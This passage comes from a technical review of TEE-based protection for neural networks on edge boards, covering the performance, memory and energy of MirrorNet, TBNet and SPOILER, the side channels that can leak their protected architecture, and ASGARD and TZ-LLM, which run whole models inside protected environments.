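| Channels | Fixed costs | Sending the data | Multiply-adds | Total | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 15 | 567 | 1,433 | 59% |
| 2 | 850 | 31 | 2,268 | 3,149 | 27% |
| 4 | 850 | 61 | 9,073 | 9,985 | 9% |

Sending more channels takes very little time compared with computing on them. Going from two channels to one saves only 1.7 milliseconds in this layer, and a one-channel branch barely protected MirrorNet's larger networks.

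### How far to trust these numbers

The fitted lines describe small layers on one board, with one configuration of OP-TEE and one set of C routines. Even on that board, Liu and colleagues had to multiply the summed layer estimates by 1.6, a factor they took from VGG-7, to allow for moving and allocating memory. The adjusted estimates were within 5% of the measured values for VGG-11 and VGG-16, but 26% too high for LeNet-5.

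The constants also appear to overlap in the LeNet-5 result. A standard LeNet-5 has two convolutions and three dense layers, so its secure branch would need five calls, one convolution, and three dense layers. The constants alone would add up to 3.6 milliseconds, but the whole secure branch added only 2.72 milliseconds. Perhaps the layer constants already include part of the time a call takes, in which case summing all the constants counts that part twice.

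The time a call takes also varies widely between setups. Amacher and Schiavoni (2019), in *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*, measured 110 microseconds to enter the TEE and 47 to return on the same model of board with the processor at full speed. On the slightly newer Pi 3B+, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, found that one call took 1.97 milliseconds with 16 MB of secure memory and 57 milliseconds with 500 MB.

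The reason is that OP-TEE was rebuilding its page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, at every call. More secure memory meant more tables. Xie and colleagues changed OP-TEE to keep the tables for the whole session, and a call then took 0.142 milliseconds however much memory they reserved. (This assumes that only one trusted application is running, which is reasonable on a small board.)

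Two-branch designs are unusually sensitive to this problem because they make so many calls. With one call for each of VGG-16's 16 weighted layers, the calls would take about 2 milliseconds per image at the lowest of these figures and 0.9 seconds at the highest. A developer who enlarges the secure memory to make a network fit, as researchers often do, should measure again how long a call takes.

Each multiply-add could take much less time than in MirrorNet's fit. At the Pi 3B's full speed of 1.2 GHz, 0.03938 microseconds per multiply-add is about 47 clock cycles, which suggests that the code was far from optimal. Xie and colleagues made inference in the TEE 3.13 times faster on average just by using stronger compiler settings and a small maths library. With faster code, the fixed overheads would make up a larger share of the total time.

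### MirrorNet and TBNet have different baselines

The published end-to-end times for MirrorNet and TBNet both come from a Raspberry Pi 3B. Liu and colleagues compared a version of MirrorNet that had four channels in its secure branch to the unprotected original running in the REE. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared TBNet to the original running entirely in the TEE.

| Design | Network | Baseline | Baseline time | Substitute's time | Change |
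|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorNet | LeNet-5 | Original in the REE | 8.26 ms | 10.98 ms | +32.93% |
| MirrorNet | VGG-7 | Original in the REE | 717 ms | 724 ms | +0.99% |
| MirrorNet | VGG-11 | Original in the REE | 1,246 ms | 1,255 ms | +0.72% |
| MirrorNet | VGG-16 | Original in the REE | 4,530 ms | 4,552 ms | +0.48% |
| TBNet | VGG18 | Original in the TEE | 2,398 ms | 1,959 ms | −18% |
| TBNet | ResNet-20 | Original in the TEE | 3,743 ms | 3,267 ms | −13% |

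MirrorNet's percentage overhead is small for the larger networks mainly because their exposed branches are slow. The secure branch added 2.7 milliseconds to LeNet-5 and 22 milliseconds to VGG-16. If a GPU or better code made VGG-16's exposed branch 50 times faster, those 22 milliseconds would be an overhead of about 24%.

However, the secure branch adds so little running time that MirrorNet could have used more than four channels for VGG-16, the network it protected worst. Doubling the channels to eight would increase the added time from 22 milliseconds to at most 88, which is still under 2% of VGG-16's running time. Sixteen channels would add less than 8%. These are rough limits that assume the wider layers still fit comfortably in memory.

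TBNet's speedups are 1.22 times for VGG18 and 1.15 times for ResNet-20. The table does not show whether TBNet or MirrorNet is faster, because that comparison requires knowing how long the same original network takes in both the TEE and the REE. In their OP-TEE benchmark, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that a small dense network took 10% to 14% longer to train in the TEE than in the REE. If the same were true of VGG18 inference, the original would take 2.1 to 2.2 seconds unprotected in the REE, and TBNet would be faster than the unprotected original. That could happen because TBNet prunes the network, but nobody has measured it.

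The networks also differ. MirrorNet's VGG-16 took 4.5 seconds in the REE, while TBNet's VGG18, whose name suggests a deeper network, took 2.4 seconds in the TEE on the same type of board. Either the layers or the code must be very different.

Pruning also makes TBNet's speedup hard to interpret. Liu, Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner's model is already so compact that further pruning would reduce its accuracy, but TBNet also loses 0.57 points of accuracy on VGG18 with CIFAR-10. A fairer baseline would be the owner's model, pruned until it lost the same amount and then run in the TEE. This pruned model might well be faster than TBNet.

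### Secure memory

TBNet used up to 2.45 times less secure memory than the original did in the TEE. The largest saving was for VGG18 on CIFAR-10.

Weights are only part of what has to fit in secure memory. Xie and colleagues also count the feature maps, other intermediate results, and the trusted OS. They calculate that a MobileNet with a 17 MB model file needs 133 MB, and a 44 MB ResNet-18 needs 144.5 MB. The secure branch of a two-branch substitute also needs room for the incoming feature maps, so a developer who looks only at the size of its weights could badly underestimate how much memory it needs.

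Keeping the whole network in the TEE's memory at once can matter more for speed than reducing computation. When Liu, Chen and colleagues did this with their small network, training took about 400 seconds, compared with almost 6,000 when they loaded one layer at a time from encrypted storage. Inference would slow down less, because it only reads the layers and doesn't write them back, but a secure branch that stays loaded avoids this delay.

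Two-branch substitutes are much harder to run on microcontrollers, the simplest chips with TrustZone. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), these chips have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, which must hold both the software that runs the network and the network's private part. Four channels of 24 by 24 numbers take 9 kilobytes, so even a branch as thin as MirrorNet's would be a tight fit. Frequent switches between the secure and normal worlds also stall these slow processors.

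### Running the branches in parallel

MirrorNet's measured times come from running the branches in turn. The REE computes a layer, calls the TEE and waits for it to finish, so the total time is the sum of both branches' times plus the time spent on the calls. TBNet's published procedure also alternates between the branches, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues mention multithreading and GPUs only as possible improvements.

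One-way transfer makes waiting unnecessary, because the REE can start its next layer while the TEE is still processing the last feature map. Kang and colleagues designed SPOILER to work this way. In simplified form, their formula for the time per image is

time = B₀ + max(S₁, B₁) + max(S₂, B₂) + … + max(S_K, B_K).

- B₀ is the time the exposed branch takes before the first transfer.
- B₁ is its time between the first and second transfers, and so on. B_K covers everything after the last transfer.
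- S₁ is the time to send the first feature map and process it in the TEE, and so on.
- K is the number of transfers.

Suppose the exposed branch takes 2 milliseconds before the first transfer and 3 in each of the three intervals that follow, while the secure branch takes 2, 4 and 1 in those same intervals. The branches would take 11 + 7 = 18 milliseconds if run one after the other, but 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 12 in parallel, only one more than the exposed branch alone.

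The extra millisecond comes from the second interval, when the REE has to wait for the TEE. If feature maps could queue in ordinary memory, the REE would keep running, the TEE would catch up in the third interval, and the total would be 11 milliseconds.

Kang and colleagues tested SPOILER on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a far more powerful board than a Raspberry Pi. It has a 12-core processor, a GPU and 48 MB of secure memory, of which SPOILER could use 24 MB. They compared SPOILER with an unprotected network on the GPU and with DarkneTZ, which protected the last one, two or three layers. SPOILER ran in tens of milliseconds or less and was faster than DarkneTZ, which often ran out of secure memory with just two layers inside.

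For VGG16-BN on CIFAR-100, SPOILER was faster than the unprotected network. This contradicts the formula, in which the total time is at least that of the exposed branch. Kang and colleagues explain that the secure branch can finish without waiting for the rest of the exposed branch. If so, the last term should be S_K alone, and the exposed layers after the final transfer don't affect the answer, so a developer could leave them out of the product.

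The timing comparison does not include TBNet. Kang and colleagues argue that TBNet leaves the GPU idle while it waits for the TEE, but they did not measure this. TBNet's design doesn't require the GPU to wait, since its exposed branch could run ahead of the secure one, as SPOILER's does. The more likely problem is that TBNet's secure branch is nearly as large as its exposed one. On a board like the Orin, the GPU would finish early, but the answer would still have to wait for the CPU. SPOILER addresses this by searching for a small secure branch.

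A GPU does not always speed up the calculation on weaker boards. Sun, Jiang and colleagues found that small layers on a HiKey 960 ran faster on the CPU. With ResNet18 and 32 by 32 pixel images, the calculation took 0.219 seconds entirely in the TEE, but 0.497 seconds with GroupCover, which sends the large layers to the GPU. With 128 by 128 pixel images, GroupCover was faster, taking 0.510 seconds compared with 1.288 seconds entirely in the TEE. MirrorNet and TBNet have been tested only on small images, so moving their exposed branches to a phone's GPU might not speed them up much unless the images are larger.

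### Energy

The MirrorNet, TBNet and SPOILER papers report no energy measurements. Kang and colleagues did run SPOILER with the Orin limited to 15, 30 and 50 watts, and found settings that met their accuracy and security targets at each limit.

Measurements of other designs suggest that energy use depends mostly on running time. The Pi 3B+ that Xie and colleagues used drew 2.06 watts when idle and about 2.4 while running a network in the TEE, so most of the energy just keeps the board on. Processing one image with the Darknet Reference network took 11.2 joules in the TEE, 7.5% more than in the REE. If TBNet's board drew a similar 2.4 watts, its VGG18 would use about 4.7 joules per image, compared with 5.8 for the original in the TEE.

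The calls themselves use very little energy. Amacher and Schiavoni measured at most 12.1 nanowatt-hours, or about 44 millionths of a joule, for an empty call, so sixteen would use less than a thousandth of a joule.

Splitting a network does not necessarily save energy. Xie and colleagues compared running ResNet-18 entirely in the TEE with a DarkneTZ-style split that protects only the last layer. The full-TEE version took 18.7 seconds and 45 joules per image, while the split took 52.8 seconds and 123 joules. However, only the full-TEE version used the faster code. Without it, that version would have taken nearly 60 seconds, so the gap is due more to the code than to splitting.

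Mo and colleagues measured about 3% higher power consumption when DarkneTZ protected the last layer. On the HiKey 960, TensorShield used 7% more energy than an unprotected network running on the GPU, but on the Raspberry Pi it used 61% more than an unprotected network running on the CPU.

### Does the exposed branch earn its place?

A secure branch deployed alone exposes no weights and needs only one call to the TEE per image, to receive the image and return the label. Attackers also cannot tamper with feature maps passing between branches, but using the secure branch alone reduces accuracy.

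In the retraining test on CIFAR-10, TBNet's secure branch alone was 3.15 points less accurate than the complete substitute for VGG18, and 2.27 points less accurate for ResNet-20. (The paper's figures of 3.72 and 2.86 points use the original models as the baseline.)

For VGG18, this loss raises the error rate from 9.28% to 12.43%, so a user would see about a third more mistakes. But the secure branch alone would also be faster. TBNet's two branches are nearly the same size and run on the same processor, so each probably accounts for about half of the 1.96 seconds. The memory saving gives a similar estimate. If time shrank in proportion to memory, the secure branch would take 2.40 ÷ 2.45, or 0.98 seconds.

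| VGG18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Time per image | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, wholly in the TEE | 91.29% | 2.40 s | No weights |
| TBNet | 90.72% | 1.96 s | A branch that is 69.80% accurate alone |
| Secure branch alone, retrained | 87.57% | About 1 s (estimated) | No weights |

On this evidence, TBNet's exposed branch is hard to justify on a Raspberry Pi. A developer who cares most about accuracy can run the original in the TEE, which is more accurate than TBNet, exposes nothing and takes 0.44 seconds longer. One who cares most about speed can use the secure branch alone. TBNet makes sense between these two, when the original doesn't fit in secure memory and three points of accuracy are worth an extra second and an exposed classifier. (The originals must have been able to run in the TEE in some form, since Liu, Zhou and colleagues timed them there.)

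The secure branch could probably do better on its own than these figures suggest. TBNet chose the branch's channels by how much they mattered to both branches together, and a network pruned to work alone would keep different ones. The network slimming results suggest that such a network could be small and still accurate.

Running TBNet's branches in parallel would reduce the time penalty, perhaps to almost nothing, but the answer could not arrive before the secure branch finished. The exposed branch can therefore save time only if it lets the developer use a smaller secure branch than would be needed without it. MirrorNet and SPOILER both use a smaller secure branch in this way. MirrorNet's has at most four channels and would almost certainly classify poorly by itself, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

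SPOILER makes the best case for an exposed branch because it runs most of the computation on a GPU. Its ViT-Base was 98.74% accurate on CIFAR-10 within the 24 MB limit. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) compressed a smaller vision transformer until it ran entirely in the TEE of a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older board. The compressed model was 96.48% accurate, used at most 22 MB of secure memory and took 1.08 seconds per image. The boards and networks differ, but SPOILER's accuracy advantage of about two points and its much shorter running time suggest that an exposed branch can be worthwhile on a device with a strong GPU.

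An exposed branch reduces overhead the most when it does most of the computation, but that also makes it most useful to an attacker who steals it. In MirrorNet, VGG-16 had both the lowest overhead and the most accurate exposed branch. SPOILER tries to avoid this problem by poisoning its exposed branch, but it is unclear whether it sacrifices security for speed until someone tests an attack on the feature maps.

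## What can still leak from the protected side?

MirrorNet and TBNet both treat the TEE as a black box, which ignores several ways information can leak. The exposed branch resembles the secure one, each call takes a measurable amount of time, and a running processor gives off electrical signals. Some TEEs also have flaws that give an attacker access.

### How much of the architecture TBNet hides

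TBNet's final rollback is meant to hide the secure architecture, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran no attack to recover it. The following table is therefore an inference from their published method. It assumes the attacker knows that the developer used TBNet with 10% pruning.

| Feature of the secure branch | What the attacker can infer from the exposed branch |
|---|---|
| Number and order of layers | The same in both branches |
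| Layer types and kernel sizes | The same, since both branches began as one architecture |
| Total number of channels | About nine tenths of the exposed total |
| Channels in each layer | No more than in the matching exposed layer |
| Which channels are missing | Unknown, apart from some hints |
| Skip connections in a ResNet | Unknown, unless the attacker recognises the network |

An attacker may be able to use the exposed batch-normalisation weights to guess which channels are missing from the secure branch. The rollback probably restores the exposed weights that helped decide which channels to prune in the last round, so a channel with a very low exposed weight is more likely to be missing. The guess is far from certain, because pruning depended on the sum of the exposed and secure weights, and the secure weights stay hidden.

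A thief who wants a good architecture doesn't need to work out exactly which channels the secure branch lacks. The exposed architecture includes every channel position in the secure branch and is only slightly larger, so the thief can train that instead (after adding skip connections, for a ResNet). This avoids a search through about 10¹⁴⁰ possibilities if 100 of the exposed branch's 1,000 channels were removed.

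The original model's widths are also hidden, but an attacker may guess them if the developer started from a standard network. A standard VGG-16 has 4,224 convolution channels, and three rounds of 10% pruning leave about 3,079. An attacker who counts 3,079 channels in the exposed branch can divide by 0.9 three times and recognise VGG-16's total. This would not work for the architectures most worth hiding, which are custom networks with unusual widths.

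Rolling back further would hide more. After three rounds, the secure branch would have about 73% of the exposed branch's channels instead of 90%. But the exposed branch would also be larger and might be more useful to a thief.

MirrorNet hides less of the secure branch's architecture than TBNet does. The REE sends as many channels as the secure convolution produces, so the size of the shared buffer reveals the secure branch's width, and the exposed layers reveal the rest. SPOILER hides more because its developer searches for the secure architecture separately. An attacker can see where feature maps leave the exposed branch and how large they are, but not what kind of block receives them.

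### What the length of a call reveals

Every call to the TEE goes through the driver described in the Linux kernel documentation page *OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment)*, so someone with root access can record when each call starts, how much data it carries and when it returns.

Liu and colleagues measured an almost linear relation between a secure layer's workload and its running time, so an attacker can estimate the workload by timing the layer. The exposed branch already shows the kernel size and feature map size, which leaves the number of channels as the main unknown.

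In MirrorNet's example layer, each extra channel adds more than a millisecond, so widths of one to four channels are easy to tell apart. TBNet's widths are harder to measure exactly, because adding or removing one channel in a layer with 50 output channels changes its workload by only 2%, and memory handling can change the time by more than that. Repeating the measurement averages out random noise but doesn't correct a consistent error in the attacker's formula. Timing would probably reveal TBNet's widths to within a few channels, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

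Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, showed that even a network's total running time can help an attacker copy it. They tested VGG-style networks on CPUs, without a TEE, and found that running time grew linearly with the number of layers. They estimated a network's depth from its running time, then used an automated search to find an architecture of that depth that imitated the network's answers. The resulting model's accuracy was within 5% of the target's.

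A two-branch substitute usually calls the TEE once per layer, while a network wholly inside the TEE needs only one call per image. The attacker can therefore observe the TEE's activity layer by layer, rather than only the total for each image. Accuracy tests do not measure this disadvantage of the two-branch design.

One-way transfer offers a simple way to reduce the leak. Since the exposed branch never needs a result from the TEE, the REE could run the whole branch, store all its feature maps in ordinary memory, and then call the TEE once. For a standard VGG-16 on 32 by 32 pixel images, the stored maps would take only about 1.1 MB. The two branches could no longer run in parallel on the same image, but on a board that already runs them in turn, the single call would also save world switches. Neither paper tests this arrangement.

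### The cost of hiding the timing

Another option is to pad each call so that it lasts longer than its computation needs. TBNet could make each secure layer take as long as it would if it had as many channels as the matching exposed layer. An attacker who timed the calls would then learn nothing about the secure layer's width beyond what the exposed branch already shows.

A layer with nine tenths of the input and output channels does 81% of the multiply-adds, so padding would make the secure branch take about 23% longer. For TBNet's VGG18, which takes 1.96 seconds per image, this would add roughly 0.2 seconds and use up nearly half of the time TBNet saves over running the original in the TEE. (This estimate assumes that pruning affects all layers equally.)

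Padding adds more delay if the developer also wants to hide differences between layers. If four layers take 2, 4, 10 and 4 milliseconds, padding each to 10 milliseconds doubles the total from 20 to 40.

Some defences change the network itself. In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) split layers and insert extra ones that don't change the result, until all layers look similar in timing and memory use. This made networks about 1.4 times slower on desktop GPUs, while they put the slowdown from hiding memory accesses with noise or constant shuffling at about ten times. But DNN-Alias is meant to disguise the order and types of layers, which TBNet's exposed branch already reveals.

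*NeurObfuscator* (2021) can disguise a layer's width, for example by adding channels or repeatedly adding zeros to its output. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a later attack can learn to reverse such disguises. *SparseLock* (2023) also criticises padding and widening layers because these methods add a lot of computation and still leave some memory patterns visible.

Memory access patterns can also reveal the network's output. A common implementation of ReLU writes to memory only when a value is below zero, so the pattern of writes depends on the image. In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) observed these patterns on Intel's SGX and could predict the network's label for an encrypted image with 97% accuracy on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Code that accesses memory in the same way for every input prevents this leak.

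Removing the dependence increased running time by 17.18% on average. This protects the user's images, but Grover and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture and don't try to hide the running time. Hiding nearly every access to code and data adds far more overhead. *EnclaveTree* (2022) cites an overhead of about 51 times for Obfuscuro, a general-purpose system that does this on SGX.

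### DNN Latency Sequencing

The strongest evidence that an architecture can leak from a TEE comes from SGX. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured how long individual processor instructions took while a network ran inside an enclave, SGX's protected area. An attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt the enclave repeatedly and so time almost every instruction.

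A single timing reveals very little, but a long series contains patterns, because different types of layer call different functions and wider layers repeat the same steps more often. Park and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 random networks to recognise these patterns, then tested them on 100 others for each of three common software libraries.

| Library | Architecture details recovered, average | Worst single network | Convolution widths recovered |
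|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% | 96% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% | 89% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% | 83% |

The attack found the correct number of layers in every test. With Darknet, it also identified 96% of skip connections. TBNet's exposed branch mainly conceals layer widths and skip connections, so an equally accurate attack on a phone would reveal most of the architecture it hides.

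The attacker in these tests had some advantages: they could run the network many times (Park and colleagues averaged 50 recordings for each network), knew which version of the library it used, and had a copy of the program. A developer who wrote custom code and kept it encrypted would make the attack harder. However, OP-TEE's developer builds store trusted applications in an ordinary Linux directory, so an attacker could copy any that the developer had not encrypted.

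The attack recovers no weights, but knowing the architecture can help with other attacks. Park and colleagues created images designed to fool a model with the recovered architecture, then tried them on the protected network. These images fooled a LeNet 57.8% of the time, compared with 34.0% for images made using the best of four well-known architectures. For VGG-7, the rates were 83.4% and 46.0%.

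### What carries over to TrustZone

Park and colleagues argue that their method would work on any TEE where an attacker can collect the same kind of timings. They cite two studies, *Hardware-Backed Heist* (2019) and *Load-Step* (2021), in which researchers repeatedly interrupted TrustZone's secure world to observe the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Hardware-Backed Heist* extracted signing keys from Qualcomm's version of TrustZone. The studies show that fine-grained observation is possible on Arm, but not that it reveals a network's architecture. Park and colleagues did not test their own attack on Arm.

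The cache alone could leak useful information about the protected side. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes Cache Telepathy, an attack that recovered structural details of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by monitoring a cache shared with the attacker's program. That attack ran on ordinary processors without a TEE, and the attacker had to know the mathematical library. An attacker targeting TrustZone would face a different cache and a much smaller network.

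Some attacks on SGX don't transfer directly to OP-TEE. An SGX enclave relies on the untrusted operating system to manage its memory, so the operating system can see which memory pages the enclave uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) uses this "controlled channel" to recover a network's weights, which is more serious than leaking its architecture. OP-TEE manages its own page tables, which should prevent Linux from observing the secure branch in this way.

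The best defence, AEX-Notify, lets an enclave respond to interruptions and disturbs the attacker's measurements. Park and colleagues recommend it, but it doesn't transfer to TrustZone either, because it depends on an instruction specific to Intel's processors.

### Power and electromagnetic signals

An attacker who owns the device can also measure it physically. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Arm board with an Nvidia GPU, and recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals with a probe placed above it. Networks from the same family produced similar patterns, but their running times differed enough to tell them apart. One recording was enough to identify an architecture.

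This was an easier task than recovering TBNet's secure branch. The attacker knew that the network was one of 15, whereas pruning produces a network that is not on any such list. Horváth and colleagues also trained their classifier on the device they attacked. They measured the GPU, which in a two-branch substitute runs the branch that anyone can already read.

An earlier experiment they cite is more relevant to the secure branch. It identified similar architectures from the power consumption of a Raspberry Pi's CPU. The experiment did not involve a TEE, but TrustZone restricts access to memory and does not suppress electrical signals. Weights may also be at risk. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that edge GPUs leak them, though this again concerns the GPU and not the secure world.

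The standard protection is masking, which splits each secret number into random parts so that no single measurement depends on the secret. (Unlike the masks in ShadowNet and TEESlice, this kind of masking randomises the TEE's own computation.) *Double Strike* (2026), which shows how to break a lower-overhead alternative, reports that masking increases overhead quadratically. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that describes masking as infeasible on microcontrollers. On larger boards, masking would slow down the part of the network that is already slowest.

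### When the TEE itself fails

These leaks all happen while the TEE's isolation holds, but the isolation can also fail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the MirrorNet paper that TrustZone has known security issues, but neither MirrorNet nor TBNet protects against them.

The attack on Qualcomm's TrustZone shows how a small leak could have large consequences. A signing key is only a few hundred bits long, whereas even a small secure branch has thousands of weights, so an attack that extracts a key wouldn't necessarily extract a network. But the device usually stores the secure branch in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it is short too. A thief who obtained that key would have the architecture and every weight. (The published attack targeted a different kind of key, so it doesn't show that this one would leak.)

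Bugs in the trusted application are another risk. A two-branch substitute passes many buffers from the REE to the TEE, and an attacker can fill them with anything. If the application uses a false buffer size without checking it, for example, it might read or overwrite the wrong part of secure memory. The code for a small secure branch can be short, which makes it easier to check.

TrustZone controls which software and hardware components may read secure memory, but it does not itself encrypt the contents. If the device has no separate memory encryption, an attacker with physical access and the right equipment might read data as it travels between the processor and the memory. This matters more for a phone or camera than for a cloud server, because a thief can take the device apart.

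### The Raspberry Pi 3 is not a secure board

MirrorNet and TBNet both ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, which lacks even the basic isolation. In the documentation page *Raspberry Pi 3*, OP-TEE's developers warn that their version for the board "IS NOT SECURE" and is solely for education and prototyping. The processor can switch between a normal and a secure state, but the board lacks the hardware to protect memory and peripherals or to ensure that only approved software starts.

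OP-TEE cannot make up for this, because it relies on the underlying hardware for isolation. On this board, the trusted OS is part of a file on the memory card, which the owner can replace. The documentation also explains how to attach a hardware debugger and pause OP-TEE while it runs. This helps developers, but on a finished product it would let a thief inspect the secure branch directly.

The Raspberry Pi 3 is still reasonable for measuring speed, since its processor runs the same kind of code and performs the same world switches as the processor on a secure board. Real memory protection might change the times slightly. But a MirrorNet or TBNet model shipped on a Raspberry Pi 3 would not keep its secure branch secret from the device's owner. A product would need a board whose manufacturer supports secure boot, enforces the boundary around secure memory and lets the developer disable debugging.

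## Is a split still needed if the whole model can run in the TEE?

Every split, including the two-branch substitute, is designed for a TEE with little memory and no accelerator. Several recent systems remove one or both of these limits, so a complete model can run inside the TEE. An attacker then has no exposed weights to analyse and can learn about the model only from its answers and side channels.

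### ASGARD brings the NPU inside the boundary

ASGARD (Moon et al., 2025) protects the model with a hypervisor instead of TrustZone's secure world. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Arm processors run applications at the lowest of four privilege levels, the Linux kernel at the next, the hypervisor above it and the secure monitor at the top. An attacker with root access to Linux therefore controls only the lowest two levels.

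ASGARD extends pKVM, a small protected hypervisor in Android, and runs the model in its own virtual machine. Linux still allocates the virtual machine's memory, but the hypervisor controls access to it. Linux translates each program's addresses into addresses it treats as physical, and the hypervisor translates those into the real physical addresses. If the hypervisor provides no translation for a page of memory, Linux cannot reach that page. The protected pages can come from anywhere in ordinary memory, and the virtual machine in the tests had 512 MB.

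The NPU is harder to protect because it reads memory directly, without going through the processor's translation. A separate unit, the IOMMU, controls which memory the NPU can reach. ASGARD uses it to hand over the NPU safely, a method known as secure passthrough:

1. During secure boot, before an attacker can act, the hypervisor takes control of every IOMMU and of the NPU's reset switch.
2. When the protected virtual machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor removes the NPU's control registers from Linux's reach and gives them to the virtual machine.
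3. The hypervisor lets the NPU, and no other device, read the virtual machine's memory.
4. The virtual machine runs the model on the NPU, using the manufacturer's unmodified driver.
5. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor resets it so that no weights remain in its registers.

Requesting or releasing the NPU takes less than 0.04 milliseconds. Linux can take back the memory or the NPU at any time, but the hypervisor wipes them first. The virtual machine starts only if the model's provider has signed its contents and the manufacturer's lock on the device is intact. An owner who unlocks the device to install a modified hypervisor should therefore lose access to the model.

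### Less trusted code and fewer exits

A bug in the hypervisor could expose the model, so Moon and colleagues tried to add as little code to it as possible. The original hypervisor had about 12,000 lines. They added about 2,000 for the IOMMU driver and 200 for assigning the NPU. They left power and clock management to Linux, which avoided adding another 13,000 lines. This is safe on their chip because the NPU and its IOMMU share a power supply, so an attacker can't switch off the IOMMU and keep the NPU running.

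The virtual machine also contains a Linux kernel, which the NPU driver needs. Moon and colleagues disabled 471 of the kernel's 915 configuration options and removed unused programs, which cut the complete image from 28.0 to 17.4 MB. That is still far larger than the 0.21 MB trusted OS on a Samsung Galaxy S7.

Speed depends partly on how often the processor has to leave the virtual machine. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it raises an interrupt to pass the work to the CPU. Linux receives all interrupts first, so each one forces an exit from the TEE.

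ASGARD reduces the number of exits by reordering the operations. Suppose a network has two parallel paths, each with a convolution that the NPU can run, followed by a reshaping step that it can't. Running one path after the other requires two handovers to the CPU. ASGARD runs both convolutions first and then both reshaping steps, so it needs only one.

| Network | Exits, original order | Exits, ASGARD's order | Added time, original order | Added time, ASGARD's order |
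|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

(The added time is relative to an unprotected network on the same NPU. SSD-MobileNetV1 came out faster than that, presumably because the unprotected version kept the original order.)

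Reordering doesn't help networks without parallel paths, such as MobileNetV1, but MobileNetV1 needs only one exit. Its total overhead was 2.01%, including the NPU handover. On the same board, ASGARD was 4.3 times faster than a simulated version of ShadowNet, and still 1.4 times faster when the simulation left out the disguise.

### Running a language model under TrustZone

*TZ-LLM* keeps TrustZone but changes how it manages memory and the NPU. The tests used four language models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with 16 GB of memory.

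The first obstacle is providing enough secure memory. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the TEE has to borrow memory when someone uses the model. TrustZone's address space controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be an unbroken range of addresses. Linux scatters data across memory, so it first has to move other apps' data out of the way.

With simple loading, Llama-3-8B needs 11.6 seconds before it can start reading the user's prompt. *TZ-LLM* breaks this down as follows:

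| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the software and prepare the text converter | 2.31 s |
| Allocate working memory | 0.17 s |
| Clear a continuous range for the weights | 4.18 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 s |

TZ-LLM avoids most of the first step by restoring a saved copy of the software after startup. It hides much of the remaining delay by overlapping loading with computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can prepare weights before they are needed. While the NPU computes one layer, the CPU can decrypt the next, and the device can read a later one from storage. If several tasks need the CPU, computation goes first, followed by preparation for the earliest layer still waiting. TZ-LLM also divides long preparation tasks into small pieces so that they don't hold up computation.

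Afterwards, the TEE returns memory to Linux, starting with the last layers. This keeps the secure region contiguous and leaves the first layers in place, so the next request can start immediately.

### Sharing the NPU between two worlds

The second obstacle is the NPU, which ordinary apps also need. Its Linux driver and the parts of Linux it relies on total more than 60,000 lines of code. Putting a full copy in the TEE would greatly increase the amount of trusted code, and each switch between the two drivers would take 32 milliseconds.

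TZ-LLM divides the driver instead. Linux keeps the code for scheduling and power management, while a new driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE starts the protected jobs. For each of these, the TEE places an empty "shadow job" in Linux's queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, Linux calls the TEE, which then:

1. blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers;
2. waits for any ordinary job to finish;
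3. gives the NPU access to secure memory;
4. runs the protected job and returns the NPU to Linux.

The third step must come after the second, because otherwise a job that the attacker had already started could read the weights. The TEE also numbers its jobs so Linux can't repeat or reorder them.

The NPU helps most with long prompts. On the CPU, Llama-3-8B took 164.6 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), plus the 11.6 seconds of loading. The NPU reads prompts 12.5 times faster, which would cut the reading time to about 13 seconds. For prompts of this length, TZ-LLM took 13.0% to 18.9% longer than an unprotected model already in memory, so the first word should arrive after roughly 15 seconds instead of 176. Only about two of those 15 seconds would be due to loading and protection.

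Short prompts leave less computation to overlap with loading, and TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first word as an unprotected model already in memory. But a phone may not be able to spare 8 GB of memory for an idle model. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first word, and then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

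*FlexServe*, a 2026 system from the same university, avoids the need for contiguous memory by protecting individual pages through a hypervisor, as ASGARD does. On its test board, allocating 8 GB as one contiguous block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. FlexServe produced the first word 2.44 times faster on average than a TrustZone baseline that already had overlapped loading and a secure NPU.

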